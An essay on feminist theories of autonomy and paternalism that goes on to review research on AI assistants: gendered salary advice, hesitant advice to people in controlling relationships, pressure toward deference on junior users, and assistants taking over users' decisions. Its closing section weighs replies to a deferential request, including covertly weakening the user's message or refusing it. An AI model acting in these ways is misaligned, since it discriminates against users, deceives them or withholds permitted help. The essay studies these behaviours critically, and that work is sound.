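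A stricter theory of autonomy therefore reclassifies some hard paternalism as soft paternalism. On Frankfurt's theory, Helen's sister engages in hard paternalism when she cancels the van, since Helen wholeheartedly wants to follow her husband. On Stoljar's theory, Helen's wish isn't autonomous, so her sister can say that she is only doing what Mill would do at the bridge, and she doesn't have to argue that adults may be overruled for their own good.

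The comparison with the bridge also makes the sister's interference sound milder than it is. We can let go of Mill's man as soon as we have told him about the bridge, and most people would let him cross if he still wanted to. The sister has no similar fact to tell Helen. Babbitt thought that the Deferential Wife would go on deferring even with complete information, so interfering until her wishes were her own might take years.

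### Who would lose protection

Feminists disagree about whether women like the Deferential Wife govern themselves. In her 2020 paper, Khader approaches this dispute by asking whether a theory of autonomy is useful for feminist purposes, rather than by comparing intuitions. One purpose is to limit paternalism. Another is to describe a character worth developing, since a self-directed woman is more likely to question how other people treat her. Khader argues that theories that make decent social conditions part of autonomy are bad for both purposes. Her targets are Oshana's theory, Mackenzie's, and Stoljar's 2014 proposal that an autonomous person must be able to defy oppressive norms without loss.

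On theories that make social conditions part of autonomy, oppressed people are by definition less autonomous than their oppressors, at least in that respect. Meyers also thinks that many women have weaker autonomy skills because of their upbringing, but a particular woman may have escaped this. No skill can give a woman the opportunities that her society denies her. If autonomy is what entitles people to run their own lives, she has a weaker claim to run hers than her husband has to run his. Khader adds that this would give people an excuse to treat her opinions with more suspicion than his.

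Oshana describes two women who came to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological processes. Only one lives in a society where she could leave her marriage, and she plausibly has more power over her life. But if autonomy also determines who is safe from interference, the trapped woman has less protection than the woman who can leave, which seems backward.

In *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, Holroyd (2009) had already argued that if a theory requires autonomous people to stand in certain social relations, it can't identify who should be safe from hard paternalism. Christman had objected only to theories whose social conditions are value-laden, but Holroyd thinks the problem arises however one describes the relations. Against Oshana's objections, she also defends using autonomy to identify who has this protection. Her argument therefore supports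 Khader's, although people sometimes discuss Holroyd's argument as if it were a defense of relational theories.

Relational theories might also make coercion look like a way to give people autonomy. People usually object to coercion because it violates autonomy, but if autonomy consists partly in having good opportunities, forcing a woman out of a bad situation might increase hers. Stoljar replies that women need only the freedom to do something else, and need not be made to use it. Khader answers that coercion is often the best way to secure an opportunity, as when compulsory vaccination gives people the opportunity not to have rubella. Clare Chambers similarly argues that banning breast implants may be the best way to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts.

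### What people stand to lose

Khader thinks these theories also hide how interference harms the people it is supposed to help. Her example is Lydia, an attorney and a woman of color who straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes, keeps to a certain body shape, and asserts her interests only selectively and indirectly. This makes colleagues and clients more likely to see her as competent and less likely to see her as hostile, and it may get her better cases and more raises.

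Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy all this, and her firm stops it. Other women may be better off in the long run, but Lydia has lost something she cares about. She may also have believed it was admirable not to make a fuss about small things. If her profession begins to reward people who protest, she may have to choose between this belief and her career, and may no longer know what she wants. Khader objects that if new opportunities and self-direction count as parts of a single good, we could say that Lydia has gained autonomy overall and overlook what she lost. She doesn't think such losses should always prevent reform.

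Narayan says that women can have "real stakes" in continuing practices that oppress them, as the Pirzadi women do in the income from their shrine. The stakes also differ between women. Khader points out that restrictions on beauty practices might reduce sexism but hurt disabled women, who can use these practices to resist being treated as invisible or sexless. An official who thought only about women in general could easily miss this harm.

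In a shorter essay, *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader discusses a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose. She may dream of a career, but there are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some economic security. Policymakers who don't ask her about this might try to raise her educational aspirations, which would do nothing about the lack of jobs. In other cases the problem is violence at school, and a program that keeps girls in the classroom leaves them in danger. Khader also mentions programs that deny small loans to girls who leave school, which makes the girls poorer without making school safer.

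The girl's age makes her an awkward example, because nearly everyone accepts some paternalism toward children. Stopping the marriage might be right even if she knows exactly what she wants. But whether or not her decision is autonomous, we would need to know why she is leaving school before we could help her. So part of Khader's case against interference doesn't depend on any theory of autonomy. Even if Helen's wish isn't her own, Helen probably knows more than her sister does about what would happen if she stayed behind.

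### Autonomy as an ideal of character

Lydia also illustrates Khader's other complaint, that relational theories give oppressed people bad advice. If being autonomous requires taking the opportunities that count as valuable in her own society, Lydia should keep straightening her hair because it helps her succeed, but this may reinforce the expectation that other women of color do the same. If it requires acting as an equal would in a fair society, she should ignore the expectations and risk her career. Similarly, a woman who acted as if nobody would punish her for reporting sexual harassment might lose her job.

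Khader thinks that oppressed people often have to choose between their own well-being and resisting the subordination of their group. In her view, a feminist ideal should not require them to subordinate themselves, and it should not make the victims of oppression bear most of the burden of ending it. She adds that one person seldom changes a norm by ignoring it, since changing a norm usually takes collective action.

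This complaint is less damaging to relational theories than the complaint about paternalism. A doctor can tell a patient with a broken leg that healthy people walk five miles without difficulty, without implying that the patient should try it. Oshana can likewise say that Lydia has too little power at work and let Lydia decide what to do. Khader recognizes that a theory which requires only opportunities gives people no instructions, and she concludes that it can't provide an ideal of character. Oshana could accept this, because an account of which people have power over their own lives may be worth having for other reasons.

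### Better conditions instead of interference

Relational theorists have suggested grounds other than autonomy for protecting people from coercion. According to Khader, Mackenzie appeals to rationality, Stoljar to harm, and Oshana at some points to negative freedom, the absence of interference. Khader replies that liberals usually object to harm and interference because these stop people from living autonomously. If so, appeals to harm or negative freedom don't independently protect someone who lacks autonomy.

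This reply seems too quick. Coercion can frighten and humiliate people, make them poorer, and teach them to hide things from anyone who might help. Khader herself says that feminists are cautious about coercion mainly because they worry about making oppressed people worse off, not because they believe noninterference is valuable in itself. A relational theorist can share that worry. Stoljar can call Helen's wish non-autonomous and still think canceling the van would be cruel and would probably make Helen rely on her husband even more.

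Mackenzie also thinks that when we find a person's autonomy impaired, we should attend to what she lacks, whether opportunities, skills or a sense of her own authority. On this view, if Taliban Woman lacks opportunities, the remedy is to change the laws that deny them to her, which doesn't require overruling her. *How Progressive Are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy?* (2024) welcomes such accounts but argues that they could consider transnational feminist work more fully.

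Khader objects that separating these dimensions doesn't explain why it would be wrong to sacrifice one for another. If opportunities and self-governance are both parts of autonomy, someone could override a woman's present decision in order to give her more opportunities later, and claim to have increased her autonomy. Mackenzie could reply that self-governance takes priority, but Khader thinks this would be arbitrary unless self-governance is the real core of autonomy.

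Mackenzie has a non-arbitrary reason for the priority. Overriding someone replaces her decision with one's own, and whether this wrongs her plausibly depends much more on whether she can make decisions than on how many good options she has. A prisoner with only two books to choose from can still object if a guard chooses for him. Mackenzie can therefore let self-governance settle questions about interference and still count opportunities when she asks how much control people have over their lives. Khader would say that we could simply call these "opportunities", but by this stage the disagreement is mostly about what to call them.

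In *Defending Relational Autonomy*, Humphries (2025) goes further and argues that constitutively relational theories count against the power that paternalism requires. An official who can overrule a woman for her own good has power over her, and on Oshana's theory that kind of power takes away her autonomy. This is a good objection to putting officials permanently in charge of women's lives, but a weaker one to a single act of coercion that leaves someone with more power afterwards, such as forcing a couple to put the wife's name on the deeds of their house. Humphries also accepts that many of us are less autonomous than we think, but regards this as "a problem for the world rather than the theory".

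### Respect and the right to decide

Daventry's defense of substantive theories helps explain why Helen's sister can be right about Helen and still not be entitled to cancel the van. Daventry uses Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which is a good opinion of someone, and recognition respect, which means giving a person proper weight when deciding what to do. Believing that Helen defers because of her upbringing does not by itself deny her wishes weight.

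Daventry then distinguishes having the authority to govern oneself from actually governing oneself. Having the authority plausibly requires less. Killmister, for instance, argues that the capacity for autonomy is enough to make someone a political equal, whether or not she exercises it. A woman who always votes as her husband tells her might not be governing herself, but nobody else is entitled to fill in her ballot. On this view, the claim that only autonomous wishes bar interference is false, and a theory can set a high standard for self-government without taking away anyone's right to decide.

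Calling someone non-autonomous doesn't have to express a low opinion of her. Stoljar denied that the women in Luker's study made autonomous decisions about contraception, but as Daventry points out, she was criticizing the society that taught them false norms, not blaming the women. One can also call someone non-autonomous and still admire how skillfully she deals with a bad situation. Daventry thinks it would be patronizing to pretend that an oppressed woman has all the self-direction she could want, because this would ignore one of the worst things oppression does to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar argued in a 2024 chapter, as Daventry does, that calling someone non-autonomous doesn't in itself imply disrespect.

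Daventry is right that disrespect doesn't follow from the judgment alone. But Khader also worries about how people will use the judgment. She quotes the editors of a 2018 collection on autonomy, who report that some people infer from relational theories that they need not respect women's "bad" or "illiberal" choices. Narayan has noticed similar reasoning among people who want to ban veiling. This evidence shows that people make the inference, though not how common it is. A philosopher who says that a group of women lacks autonomy therefore has good reason to add that they keep the right to decide, even if she thinks this is obvious.

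### Narayan's minimal standard

Narayan's low standard, which counts the choices of an unimpaired and uncoerced adult as autonomous, is meant to limit state interference. Helen, Joanna, Ruth and Benson's student would all easily meet it. A considerable advantage of this standard is that officials would not have to investigate people's childhoods and decide whose upbringing was oppressive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a minimal standard may be suitable for questions about paternalism and the state.

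Such a standard leaves out the subtler effects of gender norms, but these need not matter if the only question is whether the state may interfere. A more serious difficulty is that the standard depends on what counts as a normal adult. In Benson's example, the physician sincerely thinks his excitable wife is mentally ill. He could accept Narayan's standard and still make his wife's decisions for her, on the grounds that she has a serious emotional impairment. So even a low standard needs rules about who may judge someone impaired, and a way for that person to challenge the judgment.

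The exception for coercion is also risky if we combine it with the claim that only autonomous wishes bar interference. Dana turned down the promotion because she is afraid of her husband, and his threats may well count as coercion. If so, her decision isn't autonomous on Narayan's standard, and a well-meaning manager might think he could announce her promotion anyway. Her husband might then hit her again. Dana knows best what is safe, so it would be absurd if her husband's threats made it permissible for others to ignore her wish.

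The sensible response is to restrain the husband, which isn't paternalism toward Dana. We can also avoid the problem by taking Narayan's standard only as she words it, as a sufficient condition for a choice to be autonomous. People who meet it are safe from interference. When someone doesn't meet it, we still have to ask whether overriding her would help, and what she would say about it if she could speak freely.

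### One standard or two

By Narayan's standard, Helen is as autonomous as anyone else in the pharmacy. A higher standard can describe what is unusual about Helen, but if we used it to decide whose choices to protect from interference, she and many other women would be left unprotected. The obvious solution is to use a different standard for each purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults must have, from an ideal of autonomy that perhaps nobody fully reaches. Oshana similarly distinguishes political autonomy from personal autonomy, and Narayan accepts that both "thin" and "thick" conceptions may be useful.

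Khader finds splitting autonomy in this way unconvincing unless someone explains what we gain by it. But we often use one concept with different thresholds. A patient may be too ill to work but well enough to refuse an operation, and doctors don't find this confusing. It would become confusing if hospitals regularly treated a sick note as proof that a patient couldn't refuse treatment. Khader's evidence suggests that people sometimes reason this way about autonomy, which is why she wants a sharp distinction between a person's social conditions and her ability to decide.

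In her shorter essay, Khader suggests a more radical solution. She asks why we should have to show that oppression damages people's agency before we can call it bad. She compares a girl who has learned that women shouldn't earn money with a boy who has learned that men should. Both have absorbed a norm about their sex in the ordinary way, and it seems strange to say that only the girl lacks autonomy. We could say instead that her norm leaves her poorer and more dependent than his leaves him. Autonomy would then be a reason to respect both their judgments, and we would criticize the norms as unjust.

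This works very well for laws, wages and violence. The rules that stop Taliban Woman from traveling are unjust whatever they do to her autonomy. It works less well for Helen, who could have had the job and whose husband wouldn't have punished her for taking it. Her problem is that her own wishes hardly affect what she decides. Hill would call this a lack of self-respect, and perhaps we need no other description. But if we want to help her make decisions of her own, it is useful to say that she makes few now. The high standard is worth keeping for this purpose, as long as nobody uses her failure to meet it as a reason to overrule her.

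Even then, other people may sometimes give a wish less weight because of where it came from. The malnourished women whom Nussbaum met had not been demanding clean water, but the government was right not to take their silence as a reason to leave them alone, and teaching them about health did not override anyone's wishes. Helen's sister could likewise phone the hospital in the new city to ask about vacancies and tell Helen what she learns. Specker Sullivan and Niker (2018) argue in *Relational Autonomy, Paternalism, and Maternalism* that one kind of intervention between people, which they call maternalism, isn't paternalistic. Whether or not the sister's help counts as maternalism, it leaves the decision to Helen.

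Giving less weight to what Helen has asked for is much harder to justify. If her sister would help Ruth pack but won't help Helen because she thinks Helen's wish isn't really her own, she is treating Helen's word as worth less than Ruth's. Helen's upbringing taught her much the same thing. And if Helen gives in and stays, she may just be deferring to her sister instead.

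## How AI assistants now respond to deference and gender cues

Helen might also take her decision to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. These programs write replies using a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text. The assistant would have no information about Helen, her parents or her husband except what she typed and perhaps her name. Researchers have recently measured how assistants respond to small cues such as a woman's name, a junior position or a request to be told what to do. Most of them were studying bias or overreliance, not oppressive socialization, so their results apply to Helen only indirectly.

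### Salary advice for women and men

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran two experiments to test whether AI salary advice changes when only the applicant's gender changes. The first used 6,000 open-ended requests for help with a job negotiation, based on what professionals had asked an AI coaching tool during executive courses. The applicants were 35 or 45 years old, stated their gender, and wanted a job as a marketing manager, an information systems manager or a management consultant. The salaries recommended to men averaged $2,408 more than those recommended to otherwise identical women, and the men's figure was higher for every combination of job and age.

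In the second experiment, only a first name and matching pronouns indicated gender. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap averaged $5,820 but ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, so the average depends heavily on the choice of models. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the direction of the gap than on its average size.

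The gap was also modest compared with how much the answers varied. Very roughly, if we picked one answer given to a man and one given to a woman at random, the man's would be higher 54 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the model. An individual woman could easily get a higher figure than an individual man, but over thousands of users, women would on average start their negotiations from lower numbers.

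The models' advice to women and men also differed in what to negotiate for. In the first experiment, ordinary items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both sexes. But advice to women contained 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 percent of the mentions of parental leave. Advice to men contained 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement and 61 percent of the mentions of stock options or other equity.

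In the second experiment, each model ranked 25 possible terms by priority. Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and fourteen for men, and only wellness programs showed no clear difference. Remote work and parental leave each had more than twice the odds of a high ranking for women. Five hundred American adults separately rated how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more they associated a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to favor it for women.

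None of the applicants had mentioned children. Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences is discrimination, even if the models were only predicting what most women want. They also cite research in which the difference between women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms shrank once people saw how much long-term pay they would lose by choosing them. This resembles Elster's worry about the fox. If women have asked for flexible hours partly because nobody else would collect the children, a model that learns from their requests will treat a response to limited options as a fact about what women like.

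Flexible hours might be what Joanna needs, since her son has therapy appointments, but Helen's situation is different. If she asks for help negotiating with the hospital in the new city, the assistant might put flexible hours at the top of her list and a higher salary near the bottom. She seldom consults her own wishes, so she may adopt the list without asking whether it reflects what she wants. She also cannot see the list a man would have received. But this is a guess, because neither experiment involved real users or measured what anyone did with the advice. The experiments used stereotypically White names, requests in English, and American jobs, and they could not show whether the bias came from the original training text or a later stage of development.

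An earlier study suggests that the result is not limited to these models or prompts. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) asked four older models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B) what salary to request for a junior or senior specialist job in Denver. The study collected thirty replies for each combination of applicant, level and field. In various cases, the models suggested a substantially lower salary for a woman than for a man.

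Their headline figure is that 111 of 400 comparisons between groups of applicants showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about twenty at the usual threshold. But only forty of the 400 compared women with men. The rest compared ethnic groups with each other, or expatriates with migrants and refugees. The figure is therefore good evidence that these models respond to social identity, but it doesn't measure how strongly they respond to gender.

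Sorokovikova and colleagues also show that the results depend on the test. When they told a model to answer a multiple-choice exam as a woman, a man or a member of some other group, its scores hardly changed. Only five of 720 comparisons were significant, and only two remained so after a correction for the number of tests. When they asked the models to mark a user's answer instead, every significant difference between the sexes showed the models accepting women's answers more often than men's. They did so even when the answer was wrong, which doesn't help a woman who wants to know whether she has understood the question. The salary test showed larger differences in the opposite direction.

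In these experiments, the request included the applicant's persona. Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that an assistant that retains earlier conversations may already have a record of a user's sex, so a woman might receive different advice without mentioning her sex in the current conversation.

### Advice about leaving a partner

Helen's negotiation is unlikely to put her in danger, but Dana is afraid of her husband. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) examines what assistants tell people with relationship problems, using 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where readers vote on each other's comments. Van Nuenen gave four models the text of each post without any instructions and compared their replies with the highest-voted comment that met a minimum length.

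His main measure, the "leave ratio", is the number of leaving terms in a reply, such as "break up" and "walk away", divided by the total number of leaving and staying terms. Staying terms include "work on" and "forgive". The table gives this ratio for all posts and for the 153 on which at least 70 percent of qualifying comments used leaving language. Many of those 153 described controlling behavior or infidelity.

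| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models' cautious advice does not seem to result from a failure to detect harm. They used terms such as "toxic" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did. Van Nuenen had the models sort the posts by topic, and for 891 posts, all four chose a category that implied harm. On those posts, the models' leave ratio was still 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the commenters.

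One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticized her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behavior, told her she was allowed to have friends, and advised her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counseling. Across the sample, commenters used phrases that supported action, such as "you can leave", about five times as often as phrases that offered sympathy or said what someone deserved. The models used phrases that supported action only about a quarter as often as the others. Van Nuenen describes the models' pattern as recognizing harm without authorizing people to act on it.

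The difference could matter a great deal to someone like Vasanti, who knew that the abuse was bad but thought women had to put up with it. Telling her that she may leave would challenge that belief, unlike telling her that her feelings are valid. The models were also much more likely than the commenters to ask people to consider their partner's perspective, with Ministral doing so at 32 times the commenters' rate and GPT-4.1-nano at 10 times. A woman who already gives her husband's perspective too much weight probably doesn't need this reminder. However, the study did not compare deferential posters with others, or women with men.

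Van Nuenen argues that the models differ most from the commenters where the commenters are most certain. The gap between their leave ratios is wider on the high-consensus posts, but as a proportion of the commenters' ratio, only DeepSeek's fell further behind. Gemini's went from 64 percent of the commenters' on all posts to 66 percent on the high-consensus posts, and GPT-4.1-nano and Ministral also came slightly closer. All four models used more leaving language on these posts than they did overall. Van Nuenen also selected the posts because their comments used such language, which was bound to raise the commenters' score. The study is therefore good evidence that these models were more cautious than the forum, but weaker evidence that they ignored how clear a case was.

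The measure is also crude, since it counts "communicate" as a staying term even in a reply about how to tell someone that the relationship is over. Two people checked fifty pairs of replies by hand. In the twenty pairs where both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favored leaving, they always agreed on which reply favored it more.

The forum is an unusual standard of comparison because its voting system rewards blunt, confident advice, and its members hear only one side of the story and seldom learn what happened afterwards. Van Nuenen stresses that he doesn't treat their judgment as correct. Their advice to leave often assumes that the person has money and somewhere to go. Dana may have neither, and the message could put her in danger if her husband found it.

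The study used cheap models, so better ones might behave differently, and none of Anthropic's models wrote advice for it. Lack of ability is probably not the whole explanation, though. When asked to reply as a commenter on the forum would, the models showed a 38 percent smaller gap in language about leaving but a 77 percent larger gap in phrases that give permission.

### Junior and senior roles

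An assistant might also advise people differently depending on how much power they have. *Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents* (Ghanbari Haez, 2026), a summary of doctoral research, describes a set of dilemmas for testing this. In some, a person's judgment conflicts with an authority's, and in others her interests conflict with her obligations. The rest concern choices that depend on her values. The user may be a student, a patient or an employee, and in each dilemma the assistant could advise her to conform, assert herself or compromise.

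According to the summary, current models strongly prefer compromise, but they push people in lower-power roles harder toward "negotiated deference" and give people in higher-power roles more support for asserting themselves. For instance, an assistant might encourage a junior nurse to compromise with a surgeon, but encourage the surgeon to insist.

This may sometimes be good advice. Lydia, the attorney in Khader's example, asserts herself indirectly because open protest could harm her career, and the nurse may be in the same position. If she has more to lose than the surgeon by speaking up, the difference in advice might just be prudence. To show that the models were unfair to her, an experiment would have to make the risks the same for both. If the nurse still got the more timid advice, the models would be responding to her rank alone.

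The three-page summary doesn't give enough detail to tell, since it names no models and gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for this result. Ghanbari Haez cites an earlier publication for a related project on identity cues, but none that reports the experiments on deference. The related project uses stories that leave a character's identity open at first and then add details gradually. For example, a colleague who misses deadlines becomes "she", and then a 62-year-old woman. These cues changed the models' moral judgments of a character and how much responsibility they assigned to her, and gender often had the largest effect. Until a fuller account of the work on deference appears, the finding about lower-power roles is best treated as preliminary.

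### Asking the assistant to decide

People can also defer to the assistant itself. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how twenty models respond when a user asks them to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says he or she will act on the answer. One language model wrote the simulated users' requests, often including a reason for wanting someone else to decide, such as stress. Another graded the replies, deducting points if the assistant made the decision.

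The average score was 38.7 percent. Models typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7 percent and OpenAI's 21.2 percent, but scores also varied widely within companies. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 48.8 percent, and its GPT-4.1 only 3.5 percent.

Anthropic's models came last, however, on a test of whether an assistant respects unusual values. For example, a simulated user who cares about palindromic numbers might have to choose between such a number and more money. Models scored higher if they accepted this priority than if they steered the user toward the money. Meta's models averaged 56.2 percent and Anthropic's 23.3 percent. So an assistant that leaves decisions to its users may still try to change what they care about.

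The second test treats values much as a content-neutral theory of autonomy does, because an assistant should accept the user's priority however strange it is. By the same reasoning, it should accept Helen's statement that her husband's career comes first. Stoljar would object that a taste for palindromes, unlike Helen's priority, doesn't subordinate anyone. Sturgeon and colleagues deliberately used odd and seemingly arbitrary values, so their results don't show how models treat a value that may come from an oppressive upbringing.

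The first test has a similar gap. If Helen asked an assistant whether to take a job, the assistant could get full marks by leaving the decision to her, and she could then ask her husband. The test detects whether an assistant takes over a decision, but not whether the user then makes it herself.

People also disagree about what supports someone's agency, and an exhausted user might reasonably want a recommendation. To check the automatic marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 replies. The marking model agreed with these people moderately well overall, and better on the test about important decisions. This agreement supports using the scores to measure how the assistants replied, but it cannot show whether real users would be better off with the highest-scoring replies.

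The choice of assistant also seemed to matter in another simulation. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), four assistants advised the same seven artificial help-seekers. After allowing for differences between the help-seekers, the choice of assistant explained about 49 percent of the variation in how much the assistants supported the help-seekers' sense of autonomy, and about 74 percent of the variation in how much they frustrated it. These percentages are very rough because they come from only seven help-seekers, all of them artificial.

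### Real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models classify and summarize the conversations. In a separate check, over 95 percent of the main classifier's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

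They looked for conversations that might lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't authentically hers, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, made up 0.076 percent of conversations. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three.

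Some users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and accepted the assistant's verdict without apparently working out their own. Others asked for the exact words to send to someone they were dating, copied them, and came back for the next message, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges. More rarely, users called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of these conversations were role-play. The classifier also mistakenly flagged conversations in which the user was the master and the assistant had to obey.

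In some of these conversations, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "abusive" and told the user to leave. The four other models van Nuenen studied seldom did so, but he looked at single replies, whereas these summaries describe the more serious cases among very long conversations, in which users kept asking for a verdict. The results may differ because an assistant that is cautious in its first reply could become far more definite over a long conversation. Neither study followed the same model from early replies to late ones, so this explanation is only plausible.

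In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

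A high rating, like Helen's good mood, is therefore weak evidence that someone has kept control of a decision. It is also weak evidence that users prefer to give up control, because people choose whether to rate a conversation, they rate it as a whole, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive reply.

The ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 artificial requests designed to prompt an assistant to take over. The model was supposed to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, but choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how often the assistant took over.

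Adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them, and Sharma and colleagues consider such deference a problem only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that don't fit the person's values. This resembles Walsh's view that a nun can submit autonomously. The study therefore counts signs of risk rather than people who have lost their autonomy.

### The source of the deference and what followed

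None of these studies identified where a user's deference came from or followed her later choices. The salary experiments and the tests with simulated users had no real users to follow. The Reddit users were real, but van Nuenen kept no usernames and didn't trace what they did next.

Sharma and colleagues came closest, because they looked for signs of what users had done with the advice. In 0.018 percent of conversations, they found evidence that a user had acted against her own values. Some users sent a message the assistant had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such evidence about value judgments. They think their figures are probably too low, because they could look at only one conversation at a time and someone who regrets taking advice may never go back to say so.

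Looking for regret, much like Christman's test for alienation, can miss people like the Deferential Wife. Suppose she asks an assistant how to apologize to her husband for wanting to see her friends, and sends its answer word for word. She will probably be pleased with the message, and it will fit her values. By the standard of Sharma and colleagues, nothing has gone wrong unless those values are inauthentic, and a transcript gives little evidence of whether they are.

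If Helen, Joanna, Ruth and Dana each asked an assistant only for help turning down the promotion, it might not be able to distinguish Helen from the others by the transcript either. It would know less than their colleague in the pharmacy, who can at least see whether Dana looks frightened.

Born and colleagues call for research on whether gendered advice changes how people negotiate and what jobs they take. A study of deference could go further by recruiting users, asking about their circumstances and upbringing, and randomly assigning them to assistants that give different kinds of advice. After a year, the researchers could ask participants what they had chosen and whether they still stood by their choices. If women who received more direct advice turned down fewer promotions, the study would show that the advice had affected them. To show that it had made them more autonomous, the researchers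 would have to choose among theories of autonomy that philosophers still dispute.

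## What an AI should do with a request it suspects comes from oppression

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant, "Please write a short message turning down the promotion my boss has offered me. My husband's career comes first." She may be servile, like Helen, or she may have made a bargain, be acting on a religious conviction, or be afraid of her husband. The assistant can't tell which from two sentences. It could just write the message. Whether it should do anything else depends on how often a suspicion of oppression would be correct and what the assistant would do about it.

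### How often the suspicion would be right

A detector that sounds fairly accurate could still be wrong about more than half of the women it flags. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 women send deferential requests like this one, and 100 of the requests stem from oppressive socialization. If the detector flags 80 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 900, it makes 80 correct flags and 90 false ones, so only 47 percent of its flags are right.

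The result depends heavily on how common such requests are. If 300 of the 1,000 stemmed from oppression, the same detector would be right about 77 percent of the requests it flagged. If only 50 did, it would be right about 30 percent. Nobody knows the real share or could measure the detector's accuracy without first deciding which requests stem from oppression and leave the woman less than autonomous. Friedman and Stoljar would often disagree about whether a given request belongs in that group.

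The detector's mistakes would burden the 90 women it wrongly flagged. One of them might be Joanna, who is turning down a job she wanted so that her son can have therapy. Another might be Ruth, who has spent years thinking about her church's teaching and would now have a computer program treat it as a symptom. The 20 women the detector missed would get an ordinary reply. The 80 it flagged correctly would benefit only if the assistant then did something helpful. How much a false flag matters also depends on the reply, since an extra sentence takes a few seconds to read but a refusal could make someone miss a deadline.

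An assistant might try to guess better by using what it knows about the woman's religion or ethnic background. Suppose members of one religious minority send 200 of the 1,000 requests, and 40 of these stem from oppression, compared with 60 of the other 800. The rate in the minority is more than twice as high. But if the assistant flagged every member, it would miss 60 of the 100 women it was looking for and wrongly flag 160 others, all of them from the minority.

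Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, criticize rules that give special treatment to listed groups of users, because no such list is complete, people move in and out of vulnerable situations, and a label makes it easier to override a person's own account of what she needs. They would still let group membership raise caution before a conversation starts, on the principle that "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do".

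This is persuasive for children, because thousands of ordinary conversations with a chatbot could shape a child's idea of a relationship even if no single conversation seemed wrong. It is less persuasive for a devout adult. An assistant that looked harder at her messages would find more to question in them, even if she had written the same thing as everyone else. The same problem arises when an assistant scrutinizes users differently by sex. A man who turned down a promotion to put his wife's career first might well receive praise. If the assistant asked only women to explain such choices, it would add to the gendered advice that researchers have already measured.

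Signs in the conversation are a better guide. Xu and colleagues list handing over important choices, seeking confirmation, and signals of coercion as signs of impaired autonomy. The promotion request contains none of these. The woman has made a decision and wants help with the wording. If she had written "he says I have to turn it down", the assistant would have a reason for concern without having to guess about her childhood.

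### Six possible replies

The assistant could reply in at least six ways, which are listed roughly in order of how far they displace her decision:

1. It writes the message.
2. It writes the message and adds a relevant fact, for example that some employers will hold an offer open for a few weeks.
3. It asks one question before writing, such as whether she would have liked the job if her husband's work had not been an issue.
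4. It writes the message and also offers a second version that she didn't ask for, in which she asks whether she could do the new job remotely.
5. It secretly weakens the message, perhaps by making her sound so hesitant that her boss will try to change her mind.
6. It refuses to write the message.

Small details can change how much the milder replies pressure her. Telling her that employers sometimes hold offers open gives her information she can use. Telling her that women who turn down promotions earn less over their lifetimes may be accurate, but it is also an argument, and the assistant would have chosen it because it disliked her decision. Asking "Do you always put him first?" implies a judgment of her.

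In nearly every case, it seems better for the assistant to write the message before asking its question. The woman can then copy the text and leave, or think about the question before she sends anything. If the assistant asks first, she has to discuss her marriage before she gets any help.

A second version is more intrusive than it looks, because it is ready to send. Someone like Helen, who readily adopts other people's wishes, might assume that she ought to want the assistant's alternative, and then keep the job out of deference to the assistant. But for Joanna, a message asking about remote work could solve the whole problem. The assistant could get much the same benefit at less risk by mentioning remote work in a sentence and offering to draft that version.

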